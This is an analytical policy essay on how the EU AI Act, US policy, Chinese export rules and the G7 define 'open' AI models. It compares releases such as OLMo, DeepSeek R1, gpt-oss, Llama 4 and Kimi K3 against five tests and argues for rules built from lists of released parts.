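The Article 53(2) exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties for this class also apply to providers of open source models. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Reporting incidents will be difficult for a developer that cannot see what people do with its model.

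The threshold is a crude way to deal with misuse, and the Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. But it at least stops developers of the largest models from using a permissive licence to avoid safety work.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 53(2). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems. None of them concerns the open source exemptions.

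The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does affect open image generators, because it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new ban is in Article 5, so an open source licence gives no protection from it. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

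When people get round the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The amendment thus seems to allow for the possibility that a company that has published a model's weights can only release a safer version and warn people about the old one.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce model providers' duties only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers still have little enforcement practice to help them judge whether a borderline licence qualifies.

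### The United States, from weights to country of origin

American policy has focused more on whether people can download a model than on its licence. In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with "widely available" weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not restrict such models yet. Focusing on availability suited a study of risk, since licences do little to prevent misuse.

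The Trump administration was more enthusiastic in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told agencies to encourage "open-source and open-weight" models, which it described as free for anyone to download and modify, and left the decision to release a model to its developer. Since the plan promoted both kinds together, it did not need to distinguish between them.

A year later, the debate had shifted to models' country of origin. On 20 July 2026, four days after the launch of Kimi K3, Axios reported that officials were again considering measures against Chinese models. Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, describes several ideas from the previous year, including an executive order allowing American companies to use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data leaks. The Commerce Department had also circulated a draft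 rule based on its powers over supply chains, but officials stopped it because they feared it would stifle innovation.

According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were looking at procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese AI without banning it outright. Another option was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. Uko (2026) thought a ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce (*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*).

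If the US blacklisted Chinese AI developers, the effect on their models might depend on the licences. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company. Large American hosts might have to stop offering Kimi K3, which requires an agreement with Moonshot, but could keep offering R1, whose permissive licence requires no such agreement. So a permissive licence also makes it harder for governments to block access to a model.

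The industry replied with two letters. On 22 July, 179 start-ups organised by the Little Tech Association opposed a ban. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

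Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises the second letter's arguments. The signatories said that open weights reduce dependence on a single provider, let organisations control their own data, and help defenders match attackers who already use advanced AI. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They also defended distillation and asked for targeted action against unlawful copying.

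These arguments rest on what people can do with weights, so signatories with very different release policies had a reason to agree. Meta's Llama licences exclude its largest competitors, and OpenAI keeps its best models closed. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights Open Questions* notes that OpenAI and Google joined after the first list appeared, while Anthropic and Amazon stayed out. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*.

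Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and such a rule would not need a definition of "open".

By mid-October the U.S. government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) expected narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, along with support for American open-weight models. The purchase bans would depend on a model's origin, so they could cover even a Chinese model with all its data and code published.

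A ban based on a model's origin also needs a rule for models adapted from it. Other developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models many times, for example. A purchasing rule could cover these versions by applying to whoever first trained the weights, or exempt them by applying to whoever sells the finished product. Neither the licence nor the completeness of a release determines which test to use.

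### Export controls and published technology

Export controls often exempt what is already public, since licensing the export of something anyone can download would achieve little. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced model weights, but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

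China's commerce ministry proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in open source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open source exports.

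The exemption seems to require only publication. Chinese developers of restricted models may still need permission for the first release, because the weights are not public until then. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. If officials take longer than the usual ten to fourteen days, the delay between a Chinese model's launch and the release of its weights could grow.

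The draft also treats hosted access as the freer option, which reverses the usual order. Foreigners can use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, but giving them a copy requires one.

### Seven releases under five tests

The table applies five tests to six kinds of real release and to the imaginary company that posts its weights three months after launching a paid service. The last column is a hypothetical rule that, like the American study of 2024, covers any model whose weights anyone can download.

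| Release | G7 label | EU exemption under Article 53(2) | Open Source AI Definition | Gratis or libre | Weights-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Passes | Libre | Applies |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open Weights AI | Probably | Fails | Libre | Applies |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open Weights AI | Probably | Fails | Libre | Applies |
| Llama 4 | Weights Available AI | No | Fails | Libre for most users outside the EU | Applies |
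| Kimi K3 | Weights Available AI | No | Fails | Libre for most users | Applies |
| A fine-tuned model with no licence | None | No, but its maker seldom needs it | Fails | Gratis at best | Applies |
| The imaginary release | Weights Available AI, after three months | No | Fails | Libre for most users, after three months | Applies after three months |

OLMo's pass comes from the Open Source Initiative's volunteer trial of an early version. Apertus would do about as well, but it might get the second G7 label instead of the first because its makers published the means to reconstruct its training data rather than the data itself.

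The word "probably" in the EU column is there because the exemption depends on training compute. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters that a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model from which it made R1:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 is unlikely to have made up the difference. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the total would be under 8 × 10²⁴ even if the chips had never been idle. Both estimates leave out other work that the Commission might count, such as producing training text with a larger model.

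Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion. Even if Moonshot dropped every condition in K3's licence, the model would probably be too large for the exemption.

The biggest disagreement is over R1 and gpt-oss. Both have free and open-source licences under the AI Act, but neither is open source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition. That definition requires the training code and a detailed account of the data, which the Act does not require.

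The EU exemption and the G7's Open Weights label give similar results in the table because both depend heavily on the licence. They might differ on BLOOM and on Nvidia's models under OpenMDW, a licence that grants all four rights the Commission looks for, whether or not the Open Source Initiative approves it.

Someone who fine-tunes a model and forgets to add a licence is less likely to be covered by these rules than the table suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach this level. A hobbyist may also be outside the rules because a model counts as on the EU market only if somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity".

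"Libre" hardly distinguishes between the models that have licences. The weights-only test does not distinguish between them at all once their weights are released. That would be a serious fault in a label for researchers, but a rule against misuse has to treat them alike. The imaginary release is a hosted model under every test for its first three months, whatever its maker has promised, so whether a model counts as open can also depend on the date.

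### Which parts each purpose needs

Since no test suits every purpose, a rule-maker should begin with what the rule is for.

An exemption from paperwork makes sense if publication already provides the same information. The EU exemption comes fairly close to this for companies that build on a model, because the provider must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the means to integrate it. It works less well for regulators, because weights are no substitute for records of training and testing. It would be better to require public training code and a proper description of the data in return for the exemption. The exemption from appointing a representative in Europe has even less to do with openness, since publishing weights does not give the authorities somebody to contact.

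The second reason for the exemption is to encourage research and innovation. A volunteer group may not be able to afford a representative or a compliance department. That would justify exempting small and non-profit developers, but it is a weaker reason to exempt Meta or OpenAI.

**Public procurement** depends mostly on permission and on having a copy. A hospital that buys a chatbot wants to know that it can keep the model if the supplier fails, alter it, and hire another company to run it. R1's licence allows all this. K3's would allow the hospital to keep and alter the model, but most large hosts would need Moonshot's agreement before taking over. A purchasing rule should also cover the hardware the model needs, because the right to run a model may be of little use to a hospital if running it costs $55,000 a month. Training data matters less, except where the buyer must check the model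 for bias or deliberately planted behaviour.

For research funding, the Open Access model works with few changes. A funder can ask for the final weights, the code, a technical report and as much of the data as the law allows. It can also require an open licence, a deadline for release, and deposit in an archive from which the developer cannot delete files. The funder needs all of these so that other people can check the work and build on it, possibly years later.

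Competition authorities have to look at clauses that most users can ignore. Llama 4's best-known restriction applies only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it doesn't affect a hospital. But it excludes a handful of Meta's rivals, which should matter a great deal to an authority that wants Llama to increase competition. The authority should also look at bans on training other models, the fees that hosts pay, and how long a developer sells a model before releasing it. Published training code and data would help new developers more than weights do.

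Preventing misuse depends on the weights, the model's abilities and the hardware it needs. If safety tests applied only to "open source AI" in the strict sense, they would cover OLMo, which is not among the most capable models, and miss GLM-5.3 unless Z.ai published much more than its weights. If "open source" models were exempt, a developer could avoid the tests by choosing a better licence for a dangerous model. Requiring tests based on capability, as Amodei proposed, avoids both mistakes. The rule can then add conditions for models whose weights nobody can take back.

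*Beyond the Binary* compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard among developers or governments for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. This may be partly because the governments' rules have different purposes, so agreement on a definition of "open" would not produce agreement on when to allow a release.

### Why the label rewards open-washing

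Open Access labels mostly show that someone has done what a funder or university asked. When a grant requires an author to deposit a manuscript, the funder can easily check whether it is in PubMed Central. Calling the article "open" does not exempt the author from any requirement.

Publishers who charged authors for "Open Access" had more reason to exaggerate, but the worst result was usually an article with fewer reuse rights than its author had paid for.

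The AI Act exempts developers of "open source" models from some duties. Developers therefore gain by doing the minimum to meet the definition and by persuading lawmakers to keep it loose. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld warned in 2024 that the Act would put pressure on how the term is defined, and that relying on a single feature such as the licence would let companies call a model open while withholding information about its data.

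The incentive has limits. A company cannot get the exemption just by calling its model open source, because the Commission's licence conditions are fairly strict. Meta has called Llama open source for years, but Llama 4 would still fail those conditions. The companies with the most to gain from avoiding regulation also tend to train the largest models, which lose the exemption anyway. The duties it removes are also modest compared with the cost of training a model.

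Open-washing in the EU is therefore more likely to involve incomplete releases than restrictive licences. A developer that publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 gives users real rights, but the Act requires only a summary of the training content, which closed developers must publish too. A developer that also releases its training code and data gets no further relief from the Act's obligations.

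A better-designed exemption would give developers more relief the more they disclose. Publishing weights and instructions could replace the information that developers must otherwise prepare for other companies, and publishing training code, test results and an account of the data could replace the file for regulators. Developers would then avoid paperwork only by publishing what it was meant to record, and would gain nothing by stretching the meaning of "open".

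Besides any legal benefit, a company that calls its model open gets goodwill, free testing and help from volunteers. A ban on Chinese models could make the label a liability in Washington, at least for a Chinese company, while it remained an advantage in Brussels. Companies choose their words for all these audiences, which is one more reason for regulators not to rely on the label.

### One strict definition or a list of parts

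The case for one definition is that people can remember it. If "open source AI" always meant the same thing, a purchasing officer could put the phrase in a contract without hiring a lawyer, and a developer could meet the requirements of several laws with one release. Companies would also find it harder to blur the term. The Open Source Initiative has decades of experience with software, and software law has benefited from having one widely accepted meaning. A lawmaker who writes a new definition may leave out something important, and the AI Act's definition arguably omits training code.

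The G7 gives some support to this view. Its ministers want the communities that build and use open technology to keep a central role in deciding what openness means.

But a strict definition would make many rules useless or harmful. If the EU adopted the initiative's definition for its exemption, R1 and gpt-oss would lose relief that may be reasonable for the companies that build on them, and hardly any well-known model would keep it. A misuse rule with the same definition would miss nearly every model it should cover. A law that cited the definition would also have to name a version, because the initiative is reconsidering the current one, and a private organisation's board could otherwise change people's legal duties by a vote.

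The OECD's *AI openness* recommends more exact language than "open source", which came from software and does not reflect that a developer can release some parts of a model without the others. The OECD prefers "open-weight" for models whose weights are public. That term works well for defining which models a misuse rule covers, but a purchaser still has to check the licence.

Listing the parts makes rules longer, and a developer may face a slightly different list in every country. Governments could reduce this problem by taking their lists from a shared vocabulary, and they already have most of one in the G7 glossary. A rule could use the glossary's definitions of the separate parts without using any of the four labels, and add what the glossary leaves out, such as who keeps a copy and when the public can have it.

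Research funders learned to set specific rules for authors without first settling what "open access" meant. The Wellcome Trust required a particular licence, and the NIH specified an archive, a version of the manuscript and a date.

A hospital's contract could follow the same pattern: "The supplier will give the hospital a complete copy of the weights and the code to run them. The hospital may keep, modify and use both indefinitely, and may hire any company to host them." A supplier could offer R1 on those terms today. To offer K3, it would first need Moonshot to waive its conditions for every host the hospital might choose. The hospital would learn this before signing, whatever the supplier called the model.
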